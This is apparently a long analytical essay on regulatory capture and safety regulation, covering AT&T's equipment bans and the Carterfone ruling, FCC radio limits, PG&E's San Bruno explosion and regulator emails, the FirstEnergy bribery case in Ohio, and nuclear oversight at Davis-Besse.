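Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device of this kind. The Carterfone let someone with a two-way radio, on an oil rig for example, talk to someone on an ordinary telephone. An operator placed the telephone's handset in a cradle, and the device switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. AT&T sold no such product, but it threatened to cut off customers who used one, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter filed an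 antitrust suit, and the court sent the question of the tariff to the FCC.

According to the FCC's decision in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), AT&T made two main arguments. It said that nobody would be responsible for making the whole system work if outsiders supplied some of the equipment, and that outside manufacturers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner had found the Carterfone harmless but wanted to keep the general ban on outside equipment because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network".

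The commissioners unanimously struck down the ban. They replied that the telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. Anyone whose device no longer complied would have to rebuild it or stop using it. AT&T could not excuse the ban by saying it had not known the Carterfone was harmless, because it had banned the device without regard to its effects.

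### AT&T's protective devices

AT&T responded with a new tariff that let customers connect their own equipment, on two conditions. A device with a direct electrical connection had to go through a protective unit supplied by the telephone company. And only the telephone company could supply equipment that sent control signals to the network, such as dialing signals. Because an ordinary telephone sends dialing signals, customers still could not use their own telephones.

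The Justice Department, the Secretary of Defense and many manufacturers asked the FCC to investigate or suspend parts of the tariff. Retailers and oil companies had supported Carter, but their trade associations asked the FCC to accept the new terms. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC majority let the tariff take effect without a hearing, but insisted that this did not amount to approval. They reasoned that the Carterfone decision was about adding devices to the telephone system, not replacing parts of it such as the telephone itself. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented. He compared AT&T to an electric company that insisted on making, installing and repairing every toaster and television that its customers plugged in.

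The FCC had promised prompt technical conferences to settle the remaining questions, but none had taken place by August 1969, when it refused the Justice Department's request for a formal investigation. In the FCC's *American Telephone & Telegraph Co. (A.T. & T.), "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1969), Chairman Rosel Hyde attributed the delay to the agency's "limited in-house capabilities" on such complex technical questions. The FCC had asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. Johnson replied that an agency that delays competition is allowing itself "to be used by its regulated companies".

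### The real dangers

The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Laboratories, but also people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and a railroad.

*Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a separate chapter from the National Academy of Sciences, describes electric shock as the most serious danger. Repair workers handled telephone wires with bare hands because the wires were too fine to splice in rubber gloves, and a single cable could hold 2,700 pairs. A faulty device could send 110 volts from a wall socket down the line, and existing safety devices on telephone lines usually would not react to that voltage.

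Some equipment could also disturb other people's calls. The two wires in each pair had to match electrically, or they would pick up interference and pass it to neighboring pairs. Long-distance equipment used a tone of about 2,600 hertz as a control signal, so a device that produced a similar tone could cause a billing error or cut off a call.

Signals that were too strong also caused problems, because long-distance calls shared amplifiers, which distorted these signals and added noise to everyone's calls. Background noise drowned out signals that were too weak. People talking on the telephone had no reason to exceed the limit on signal strength, but people sending computer data did, because a stronger signal reduced their errors.

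AT&T's limit on signal strength followed from these facts. Engineers measure signal strength in decibels. A drop of 10 decibels cuts the power to a tenth, and a drop of 3 cuts it to about half.

- Calls were clearest when each channel carried an average of 16 decibels less than one milliwatt, or about 0.025 milliwatts.
- Usually only one person on a call speaks at a time, and not every channel is busy, so each user could safely send about twice that, or 13 decibels below a milliwatt.
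- The signal normally lost 1 decibel between the local exchange and the point in the network where this limit applied. The limit at the exchange was therefore 12 decibels below a milliwatt, or about 0.063 milliwatts.

The panel agreed that AT&T's limits were technically sound, but this did not mean that AT&T had to supply the equipment. The harms and limits could be written down clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to follow. The panel found that either AT&T's protective units or a properly enforced program of standards and certification could protect the network. It left the choice to others because that choice depended on economic and social questions.

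These dangers also do little to justify the original ban. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup with no electrical parts. The Carterfone had no wired connection to the telephone line, so it was very unlikely to electrocute a repair worker. It could in principle have sent too strong a signal through the handset, but the FCC examined it and found no harm.

### Registration

In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration program with published technical limits. Once a manufacturer had registered a model, customers could connect it without a protective unit. The telephone companies' own equipment had to meet the same requirements, according to the Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

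The rules covered four harms: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, faults in their billing equipment, and worse service for other people. They did not require a telephone to sound good or last long, since a bad one mainly hurt the customer who bought it. The FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations* required that no foreseeable failure of a registered device put more than 70 volts on the line for longer than a second, apart from the voltages used for control signals.

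State regulators tried to stop competing equipment from spreading. North Carolina proposed to ban it from any line used for calls within the state, which would have banned it almost everywhere, because people use the same telephone for local and long-distance calls. The national association of state commissions and 17 of its members studied 1,523 problem cases using data from AT&T, and concluded in 1973 that customers' equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

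The state commissions feared that local rates would rise if telephone companies lost revenue to other suppliers, so they were not necessarily acting to help AT&T. Their concern was legitimate, but it was about prices rather than safety.

AT&T's warnings were sometimes right. When Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries, AT&T insisted on a protective unit. The FCC assumed that four batteries could not hurt anything, but the machine had a design fault that could cause harm in some circumstances. The companies settled by building protective circuitry supplied by AT&T into every machine.

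The Fourth Circuit upheld registration in March 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. More than eight years had passed since AT&T began requiring the protective units that registration replaced. By July 1978, customers had 1.16 million of these units. United Telecommunications, another telephone company, had meanwhile proposed that each home still be required to get its first telephone from the telephone company, but the FCC rejected the proposal that August.

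Competition worked well. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000), the FCC credited the rules with lower prices and a wide range of new equipment, including computer modems. It also admitted that its limits had sometimes fallen behind the technology and it had to grant waivers for new products. It proposed to hand most of the work on standards and approvals to private bodies, and soon did so. This would have been risky in the 1970s because hardly anyone outside the telephone companies understood how equipment affected the network. The FCC had based its first limits largely on the companies' internal standards. By 2000, equipment makers and independent laboratories had their own experts.

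### Telling a safety rule from an entry barrier

These cases suggest asking whether a competitor with a harmless product can satisfy the rule, whether the rule identifies a harm that others can measure, whether it applies to the established company's own products, and whether someone other than that company decides who passes. Competitors could not satisfy AT&T's original tariff even with harmless devices, because the ban depended on who had supplied the device. The 1969 tariff set measurable limits but still reserved the telephone itself for the telephone companies. Registration did much better on all four questions, even though AT&T's engineers had worked out many of the limits it used.

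Even a fair rule can favor large companies, as Peltzman observed of drug testing, and people often worry that licenses for AI developers would do the same. The burden of proof also matters. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision to mean that a company could not ban a device just because it might do harm, and had to show that harm was at least probable. That standard is reasonable when the harm is a crackling telephone line, but reckless when the first accident could kill many people. Registration avoided the problem by requiring manufacturers to show that their devices met the limits before anyone connected them.

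The case that AT&T captured the FCC to keep rivals out is fairly strong for the years before 1968. The law required telephone companies to set reasonable terms, but the FCC allowed a ban on harmless devices even after a court had told it not to. AT&T wrote the ban, defended it and profited from it. History of Computer Communications reports that Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC's telephone bureau, later called the ban "basically a Bell System policy" that regulators had "embraced" for generations. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that the FCC eagerly accepted AT&T's weak arguments about harm in the 1940s and 1950s, until Strassburg began to demand specifics.

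It is still unclear why the agency agreed with AT&T. It may have shared the company's view of the network, as cultural capture would predict, or it may have lacked the engineers to challenge that view. Either way, the capture was probably weak rather than strong, because the agency eventually opened the market, and an unregulated telephone monopoly would have had even less reason to do so.

### The radio decision of 1927

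Moss and Decker found that broadcasters were divided over the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band, while other groups, even radio listeners, supported it. So although the refusal looks at first like another entry barrier, their finding counts against the view, held by the economist Ronald Coase among others, that broadcasters had captured the commission.

Radio makers had their own reason to oppose a wider band, according to ProMarket. If stations had moved to frequencies that existing sets could not receive, those sets would have become obsolete and listeners would have had to buy new ones. Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence of capture in this case as "essentially zero" and add that broadcasters hardly needed to apply improper pressure to get a decision that everyone else wanted too.

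In *Capturing History*, Decker and Moss (2014) trace the mistake to circular reasoning. Scholars who followed Stigler's advice to judge a policy's purpose by its effects saw that broadcasters had gained from the policy and inferred that they were responsible for it. Others could then cite the case as evidence for Stigler's theory, although those scholars had reached their conclusion by assuming the theory.

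The study clears only one of the commission's decisions. The commission also gave network affiliates 21 of the 24 clear channels, which were frequencies reserved for powerful, long-range stations, and that decision would need its own investigation. The economist Thomas Hazlett disputes the usual explanation for why the commission was created. In a book described by the Hoover Institution, he argues that in the early 1920s the Commerce Department had already found a way to prevent interference by recognizing stations' property rights in their frequencies. If he is right, there may have been a better alternative to the commission, but that would not show that broadcasters controlled the 1927 decision.

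### The dispute over radio-frequency exposure

The FCC also sets safety limits for the radio waves that cell phones and antennas emit. Critics of these limits make the opposite complaint. They say the limits are too weak, and so accuse the agency of corrosive capture.

The FCC's limits on exposure to radio waves date from 1996 and are meant to prevent the waves from heating the body too much. In experiments, animals began to behave differently when their bodies absorbed about 4 watts per kilogram. The FCC divided this by 50 to get a limit of 0.08 watts per kilogram for the public, averaged over the whole body. It allows up to 20 times as much, or 1.6 watts per kilogram, in any one gram of most body tissue, which is the limit that matters for a phone held against the head. Critics argue that radio waves can do harm without noticeable heating, especially to children and over many years.

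The journalist Norm Alster accused the FCC of capture in *Captured Agency*, a 2015 report published by a Harvard ethics center. Much of the case rests on the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Tom Wheeler, the FCC's chairman at the time, had once led the wireless industry's main trade association, and Meredith Attwell Baker, a former commissioner, was then leading the association. The industry also benefits from a 1996 law that stops local governments from rejecting an antenna over its radio emissions if those emissions meet the FCC's limits. These facts are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not show that anyone changed the limits to benefit the industry, and companies would also welcome limits that were correct.

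In 2013 the FCC asked whether it should revise its limits on exposure to radio waves, and in 2019 it decided not to. Environmental and health groups sued, and in August 2021 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. The FCC had relied on brief, largely unexplained assurances from the Food and Drug Administration. The court ordered the FCC to justify the way it tests phones and to address evidence about children, long-term exposure, harm to the environment and the spread of wireless devices since 1996.

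The court took no position on the science, left the limits in force and accepted the FCC's explanation of the evidence on cancer. The ruling therefore does not show capture, which would require evidence that the limits were too weak and that the industry had helped keep them that way. An agency of communications lawyers and engineers could have given a poor answer to a medical question without any influence from the industry. The FCC's delay after the ruling is harder to excuse. By early 2025, more than three years later, it had neither changed the limits nor published the explanation the court had ordered.

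## How did gas and electric companies influence their regulators in California and Ohio?

Outsiders rarely see what a company privately asks of its regulator, but two recent scandals exposed many such requests. In California, a dispute over a gas explosion revealed years of private email between Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the state commission that regulates it. In Ohio, the electricity company FirstEnergy admitted to federal prosecutors that it had paid for a law and for favors from the head of the state's utility commission. The California case involves both safety and prices, while the Ohio case involves subsidies and prices but not safety.

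### The explosion in San Bruno

On September 9, 2010, PG&E employees were working on a backup power supply at a gas terminal in Milpitas, California. At 5:21 p.m. a short circuit cut power to devices that measured pressure in the pipelines, according to a decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which began as the state's railroad board. The pressure rose, and at about 6:11 a 30-inch-wide pipe burst under a neighborhood in San Bruno, 39 miles away.

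The blast threw a 3,000-pound piece of pipe about 100 feet, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died and 51 were hospitalized. The fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. PG&E did not finish closing the valves on either side of the break until 7:40, according to *Pacific Gas & Electric Pipeline Rupture in San Bruno, CA*.

The pressure had stayed below the maximum PG&E considered allowable, so a sound pipe should have held. In findings printed by PublicCEO, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the rupture to a badly welded seam and called the accident clearly preventable. PG&E had laid that section in 1956, and its records described the pipe as seamless, so an engineer who relied on them would not have looked for a bad seam. After the explosion, PG&E could not produce complete records for many of its other pipelines either.

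The NTSB put part of the blame on the California commission and the federal Department of Transportation. Both required companies to test pipes at higher pressure than they would face in normal use, but exempted pipelines that were already in the ground when the rules were written. A test would probably have exposed the bad weld. The exemption may have been a favor to the companies, since it saved them money, but regulators also often spare existing equipment because taking it out of service is disruptive. To call the exemption capture, we would need to know who asked for it and what the regulators thought they were giving up.

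The NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, was harsher about day-to-day supervision. She said PG&E had for years "exploited weaknesses in a lax system of oversight" and regulators had placed "a blind trust" in the companies, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

The California commission had also appointed an independent panel, which reported in June 2011. Its main conclusion was that the rupture resulted from "multiple weaknesses" in how PG&E managed pipeline safety (CPUC, 2011). According to CBS News' *Panel Blasts PG&E And State Regulators*, the panel also criticized the commission for lacking the resources to monitor the company's safety work and for paying too little attention to concerns about the company's performance. Fox News reported that the panel thought a 2008 city sewer project might have disturbed the flawed pipe, but the NTSB did not include this in its statement of the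 cause.

"Blind trust" suggests cultural capture, while a lack of resources suggests a regulator that couldn't check what the company told it. Both may describe the same problem, since an inspector with too few colleagues has to take most of the company's paperwork on trust, and after some years that probably starts to feel normal. In this case the paperwork was also wrong, so even a very suspicious inspector could have read the file on that pipe and missed the danger unless someone tested the pipe itself.

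### Thirty-six emails a day

The city of San Bruno kept pressing for PG&E's correspondence with the commission, and the first batch came out in July 2014. The Washington Examiner's *PG&E officials removed for improper communications* reports that these records showed the commission's president, Michael Peevey, and his staff consulting PG&E about how large its fine for the explosion should be.

In September PG&E released emails about a different matter, a case that would set how much customers paid for its gas pipelines and storage. An administrative law judge hears the evidence in such a case and drafts a decision for the commissioners, so the choice of judge matters. Commission rules prohibited utilities from lobbying privately over that choice.

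Brian Cherry, a PG&E vice president, tried to influence who would handle a case before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), according to emails the commission later published. On January 13, 2014, Carol Brown, chief of staff to CPUC president Michael Peevey, told Cherry that the case would probably go to Commissioner Carla Peterman because another commissioner, Michel Florio, was too busy to take it and wanted to mentor her. "That will be a problem," Cherry replied. He wanted a judge named John Wong. When the commission chose Douglas Long, Cherry wrote, "I'm not sure we could get someone worse," according to DanvilleSanRamon (2014), a local news site. He complained that another judge had "a history of being very hard on us".

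It worked. PG&E got the judge it preferred, according to ABA Journal's *Regulator fines utility $1.05M over emails lobbying for preferred administrative judge*.

More emails followed. Washington Examiner's *California utility faces penalty in judge-shopping* describes one set about a 2010 dinner at which Peevey reportedly sought $1.1 million from PG&E in political and other donations. Peevey and Cherry also discussed at least five matters that the commission had yet to decide. If the emails are accurate, the regulator asked the company for money. He was not asking for himself, but PG&E would find it hard to refuse while those matters were pending.

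Early in 2015, according to the local news site SFBay, the commission published roughly 65,000 emails that PG&E and commission officials had exchanged between 2010 and 2014. That is an average of about 36 a day. Most were presumably routine, because a commission needs a lot of information from a large utility to set its prices. But the public broadcaster KQED reviewed the correspondence and found that PG&E executives and key officials stayed on familiar terms well after the explosion.

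Of the two commissioners who took part in the emails about judges, Peevey had once been president of Southern California Edison, another big utility, so his career fits the usual worry about the revolving door. Florio had spent decades as a lawyer for a consumer group that opposed utilities' rate increases. His involvement suggests that frequent contact can influence a regulator who never worked for the industry, although he is only one example.

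### What happened to PG&E and the officials

PG&E fired Cherry and two other executives, and Brown agreed to resign. Peevey withdrew from the pipeline rate case and from the decision on the San Bruno penalty, and left the commission when his term ended that December. State investigators later searched his home and Cherry's on suspicion of felonies, but prosecutors never charged either man.

In November 2014 the commission fined PG&E $1.05 million for the emails about judges. The vote was 3–0, with Peevey and Florio not taking part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E fined $1 million for improper emails to state utility regulators* (2014). Peterman, whose assignment Cherry had called a problem, wrote the decision. It also made PG&E's shareholders pay for the five-month delay that the scandal had caused in the rate case. SFBay's *Judge-shopping costs PG&E $1 million* put that cost at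 up to $400 million. The commission banned PG&E for a year from one-on-one talks with its decision-makers about rate cases. PG&E accepted that some of the emails had broken the rules but planned to appeal the penalty, pointing out that it had reported the emails itself.

In April 2015 the commissioners imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E for the explosion, up from the $1.4 billion that the commission's judges had proposed. Of the $1.6 billion, $850 million was to go toward making the pipelines safer. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The judge imposed the maximum fine, $3 million, and five years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge any individual employee over the explosion.

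A commission entirely under PG&E's control would probably not have imposed a $1.6 billion penalty. But by then the city and the press were watching closely and Peevey had left, so the penalty is weak evidence of how the commission behaved without outside scrutiny.

In 2011 the commission also ended California's exemption for old pipelines and ordered gas companies to test or replace every transmission line that had not been properly tested. That reform dealt with the physical cause of the explosion and did not depend on the relationship between regulators and companies. In 2016 the legislature tightened the rules on private contact between commissioners and companies with cases before them.

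### Wildfires and a separate safety office

In November 2018 a PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The commission had been responsible for both electricity prices and power line safety, and in 2019 the legislature decided to split the job. It created a wildfire division inside the commission, which became a separate body, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, in 2021. Utilities must send the office their fire prevention plans. The commission still sets prices and imposes penalties.

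The split means the people who judge a company's fire plan no longer negotiate with it over rates. The split could also spread expertise more thinly, a risk of divided oversight that Moss and Carpenter warned about. In 2022 the state auditor criticized the new office for approving utilities' plans with serious deficiencies.

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety is still at work in late 2026. Its page for the *Underground Safety Board Business Meeting 11/09/2026 to 11/10/2026* (2026) also advertises a public workshop on PG&E's ten-year plan to bury power lines. The commission still investigates fires after they happen, though slowly. Lutz (2026), in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement*, describes a settlement proposed in July 2026 over the 2022 Mosquito Fire, which burned more than 75,000 acres. Investigators had found violations of state rules on the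 design, construction and maintenance of power lines.

California utilities have a much bigger financial reason to prevent fires. A company must pay the full cost of any fire that its equipment starts, even if it acted reasonably and followed its fire plan, according to Firehouse's *California's System of Handling Wildfire Liability will Raise Electric Bills* (2026). Like the 1908 law that made railroads pay more for workers' deaths, this rule puts pressure on companies without depending on an alert regulator.

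PG&E wants the state to change the liability system. When an attempt to pass wildfire reforms collapsed in 2026, the company said it would postpone about $2 billion of investment planned for the next year (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PG&E to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). In October its chief executive, Patti Poppe, called PG&E's credit rating "a major issue that must be solved", and she also warned that customers would pay more and more for the legislature's inaction (DiGangi, 2026, *PG&E needs wildfire policy reform to manage tail risk, CEO says*).

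Samuel Insull said much the same in 1898, when he told his colleagues that nervous investors charge higher interest. The argument has some merit, since customers ultimately pay for a utility's borrowing. It may also be unfair to bill a company for a fire it took every reasonable step to prevent. But weaker liability would leave more of fire prevention to the commission and the new office, which have not yet shown that they can do it. PG&E's campaign is not evidence of capture so far, because the company made its case in public and lost.

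### What FirstEnergy bought

FirstEnergy began looking for political help after its power plants started losing money. In 2016 the company reported losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, particularly at the subsidiary that ran its nuclear plants. Two of these plants were in Ohio, and at one of them, Davis-Besse, corrosion had nearly caused a serious accident in 2002. The company told investors that one option was to seek "legislative and regulatory solutions".

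Most of what is known about those solutions comes from the *FirstEnergy deferred prosecution agreement*, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio signed with the company in July 2021. Prosecutors agreed to drop a conspiracy charge if FirstEnergy paid $230 million, cooperated and changed its practices for three years. The company accepted a long statement of facts that quotes many of its executives' text messages. The statement does not name the officials, but later trials and press reports identified them.

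Larry Householder was a Republican state representative who wanted to become Speaker of the Ohio House. In January 2017 he flew to the presidential inauguration with FirstEnergy executives on the company's jet. Over the next three years, FirstEnergy and its nuclear subsidiary paid almost $60 million to Generation Now, a nonprofit that he controlled and that did not have to name its donors. Some of the money went through a second nonprofit, which FirstEnergy executives had set up in Delaware because the law there made it harder to learn who was behind it. The nuclear subsidiary paid more than $40 million of the total while it was in bankruptcy proceedings.

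Householder used the money to help elect his allies, who made him Speaker in January 2019. In April he introduced House Bill 6, which FirstEnergy had helped draft. It became law that July and promised about $1 billion to the two Ohio nuclear plants. Opponents then tried to put the law to a public vote. Householder's side fought them with a $38 million campaign, according to ABC News' *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*, and the vote never took place.

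The law also included a provision called decoupling. Normally, a company that delivers electricity earns less when its customers use less, so it has a reason to oppose energy saving. Decoupling removes that reason by fixing the company's revenue in advance, and many environmentalists support it. House Bill 6 fixed FirstEnergy's revenue at the level of 2018, a year of high sales. The law also ended Ohio's energy-saving programs but let FirstEnergy keep collecting the money that had compensated it for sales lost to them. E&E News' *FirstEnergy says it paid millions for political favors* gives an estimate that the provision was worth $355 million to the company's utilities.

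The regulator was Sam Randazzo, a lawyer for a group of large industrial customers whose interests often conflicted with FirstEnergy's. FirstEnergy also paid his firms more than $22 million between 2010 and the start of 2019, and it admitted that it had increased its payments to him in 2015 in exchange for his group dropping its opposition to a settlement.

In December 2018 Ohio advertised for a new member of its Public Utilities Commission. The next day two FirstEnergy executives visited Randazzo at home and discussed both the job and the money still due under his consulting agreement, which ran to 2024. One of them promised afterward that he would be "paid in full, no discount". FirstEnergy wired him $4,333,333 on January 2, 2019, although it had no legal obligation to pay then. Randazzo became the commission's chair in April.

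Randazzo then helped to draft and promote House Bill 6, as FirstEnergy wanted. The company also had to file a new rate case in 2024, which it feared would cut its revenue. Its executives called this the "Ohio hole". On November 15, 2019, one executive told another that Randazzo had promised to deal with the problem the following Thursday, and that Thursday the commission canceled the filing requirement. In January 2020, the commission voted 5–0 to approve FirstEnergy's decoupling plan, over objections from its own staff. By March, an executive was texting about gossip in the commission's halls about Randazzo: "does he work there or for us?"

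### The trials so far

Randazzo resigned in November 2020. Prosecutors later charged him. He pleaded not guilty and died by suicide in 2024. A federal jury convicted Householder and lobbyist Matt Borges in 2023, and the judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five. Both men argued on appeal that Householder had only kept a campaign promise and that the Constitution protects this as free speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 27, 2026, according to Kowalski's *Supreme Court won't hear appeal in Ohio utility bribery case*. The Associated Press reported in *Supreme Court denies appeal of ex-Ohio House speaker's and lobbyist's convictions* (2026) that Borges had by then moved to a halfway house and was due for release in November.

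Prosecutors have had less success against the men accused of paying. Ohio tried FirstEnergy's former chief executive, Chuck Jones, and its former top lobbyist, Michael Dowling, over the $4.3 million, but the jury deadlocked in March 2026 after nine days of deliberation. A grand jury indicted them again in June on a combined 22 counts. WYSU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026) reports that their lawyers say Randazzo was not yet a public official when he got the money, and that he stole it from clients it was meant for. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that a former lieutenant governor testified that the two executives were still pushing someone else for chairman at the time of the payment, which is hard to reconcile with a simple purchase of the chairmanship.

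The judge excluded the agreement in which FirstEnergy admitted what the payment was for, so the jurors never heard the admission. Kowalski's *What to expect as Ohio utility corruption trial heads for a do-over* also quotes Ashley Brown, a former Ohio regulator, who thought prosecutors had explained too little about how utility regulation works. Other former executives had testified that secret side payments were common in regulatory cases. The retrial was due to start on September 28, but *FirstEnergy Trial Tracker*, a news aggregator and not a strong source, now lists it for January 2027. Both men have also pleaded not guilty in a separate federal case.

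FirstEnergy itself paid the $230 million, then another $20 million in 2024 to settle with the state. The legislature revoked the nuclear subsidy in 2021, but Kowalski reports that House Bill 6 still cost Ohio customers about half a billion dollars, partly through subsidies for two old coal plants.

### Daily contact and money

PG&E relied mainly on access. Its executives could email the commission's president or his chief of staff at any hour, and they asked for favors as casually as they scheduled meetings. The commission also depended on PG&E for information about the company's pipes. FirstEnergy also had access, but paid for it through nonprofits and consulting contracts that hid the source or purpose of the money.

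Ohio comes closer to passing the three-part test. A reasonable model of the public interest there is that customers should pay no more than reliable electricity requires, and that an official the company isn't paying should decide that amount. Carpenter's usual benchmark, the statute, is useless here because FirstEnergy helped write it. The commission's decisions on decoupling and the 2024 rate case moved policy in the company's favor. The company has admitted its intent and its payments, and the text messages connect Randazzo to the decisions almost day by day.

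Still, the commission might have approved the decoupling plan under an honest chair, since four other commissioners voted for it and nobody has shown that FirstEnergy paid them. The legislature, not the commission, granted the biggest favor, the nuclear subsidy, so Posner would not call that regulatory capture. It was bribery, and the public was better off once the subsidy was gone.

The California emails are weaker evidence of capture than their number suggests. They show that PG&E wanted a friendlier judge and got one, which meets the requirement of intent and action. But the favor concerned a rate case, and nobody has shown that the new judge's decisions were worse for customers. On safety, the public interest clearly required old pipes to be strong enough for the gas inside them, and the commission plainly fell short of that standard. But the evidence doesn't link that failure to anything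 PG&E asked for. The emails start in 2010, decades after the exemption for old pipelines, and many date from after the explosion. They may reflect habits that had made the commission less attentive for years, but that is an inference.

Corrosive capture of safety regulation in California is plausible but unproven, and a shortage of inspectors explains much of the same evidence. The evidence of capture in Ohio is far stronger, but it has almost no bearing on safety. FirstEnergy paid for subsidies and higher revenue, and the safety of its reactors was regulated by the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not by the state commission it corrupted.

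## Why did nuclear regulators fail to act on known dangers?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees the safety of American reactors but does not set electricity prices, so its record is evidence about safety regulation alone. The same is true of the agency that oversaw Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Each regulator knew about a danger years before it became an emergency and put off dealing with it.

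### A promoter and a regulator in one agency

Under a 1954 law, the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to use nuclear power, and protecting the public from the hazards. An official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), concludes that these jobs proved incompatible in a single agency.

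The early push for nuclear power came more from the government than from utilities. Officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union and wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. Most utilities held back, because reactors were expensive and nobody could rule out a disaster. To persuade them, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered research money and waived its charges for using nuclear fuel for seven years.

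An agency in that position has its own reasons to keep the rules light. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Soon afterward, the AEC let a group of utilities start building a fast breeder, a new type of reactor, on Lake Erie, despite the reservations of its own panel of outside safety experts.

Reactor orders boomed in the late 1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent. The new reactors were also much larger than any already operating. By 1967 the agency's advisers had realized that melted fuel from a large reactor might break out of the containment building. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which was meant to flood the core with water if the normal supply drained away. Engineers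 had very little experimental evidence that these systems worked. The AEC was planning a test reactor to find out, but it diverted money from that project to the fast breeder, which it considered a national priority.

In small experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. At the time, utilities were demanding faster licenses, and the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

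The utilities' demands are the kind of industry action that counts under Carpenter and Moss's test. But the AEC also had a favorite project to protect, and it might well have hidden the results even if the utilities had said nothing.

By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC. That October, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC in two, as *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts. In January 1975, the NRC took over regulation, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over development. The regulator no longer had to promote nuclear power, but it still relied on companies for information and worried about what its orders would cost them, and both mattered at Davis-Besse.

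### The warnings at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor, near Toledo, had a carbon steel lid six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine nozzles passed through the lid, most of them for the rods that control the reactor. The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can eat through carbon steel if it leaks. If the lid gave way, the water would escape, and if the backup systems then failed, the core would probably melt.

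GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, says the NRC had known about boric acid corrosion since at least 1979. In the 1980s an industry study found that the acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year. Nozzles made of the same alloy had cracked at other plants, and France responded with frequent inspections and new lids. The NRC thought the cracks grew too slowly to be urgent. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting companies' corrosion programs, which its inspectors had rarely used because they had more pressing work.

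The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse saw boric acid on the reactor lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not know what these signs meant. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. FirstEnergy had spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have let workers see the lid properly, mainly because of the cost. The NRC later conceded that its work during the plant's April 2000 refueling shutdown showed an "institutional failure" (Bell 2004, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*).

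### The order that the NRC drafted

In early 2001 a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. If a crack like that goes all the way around, the pressure inside the reactor can blow the nozzle out of the lid. That August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. By late November Davis-Besse was the only one without an inspection date that satisfied the NRC. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refueled at the end of March.

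The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reconstructed what happened next in a December 2002 report, which Arora (2013) circulated in *Davis-Besse*. The staff had good reason to suspect leaks, because Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors from the same manufacturer and cracks had been found in the other six. On November 16 the NRC's director of reactor regulation sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant down. In his cover memo, he called it "unacceptable" to run the reactor past December without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection.

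Eleven days later one of the director's managers told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor seven degrees cooler until then, and take several other precautions. On November 28 a dozen or more NRC staff discussed the offer for several hours and voted twice. In the first vote, three of them wanted to go ahead with the order. The second vote was only on whether a nozzle blowout or something equally serious was likely before February 16, and everyone agreed that it was not.

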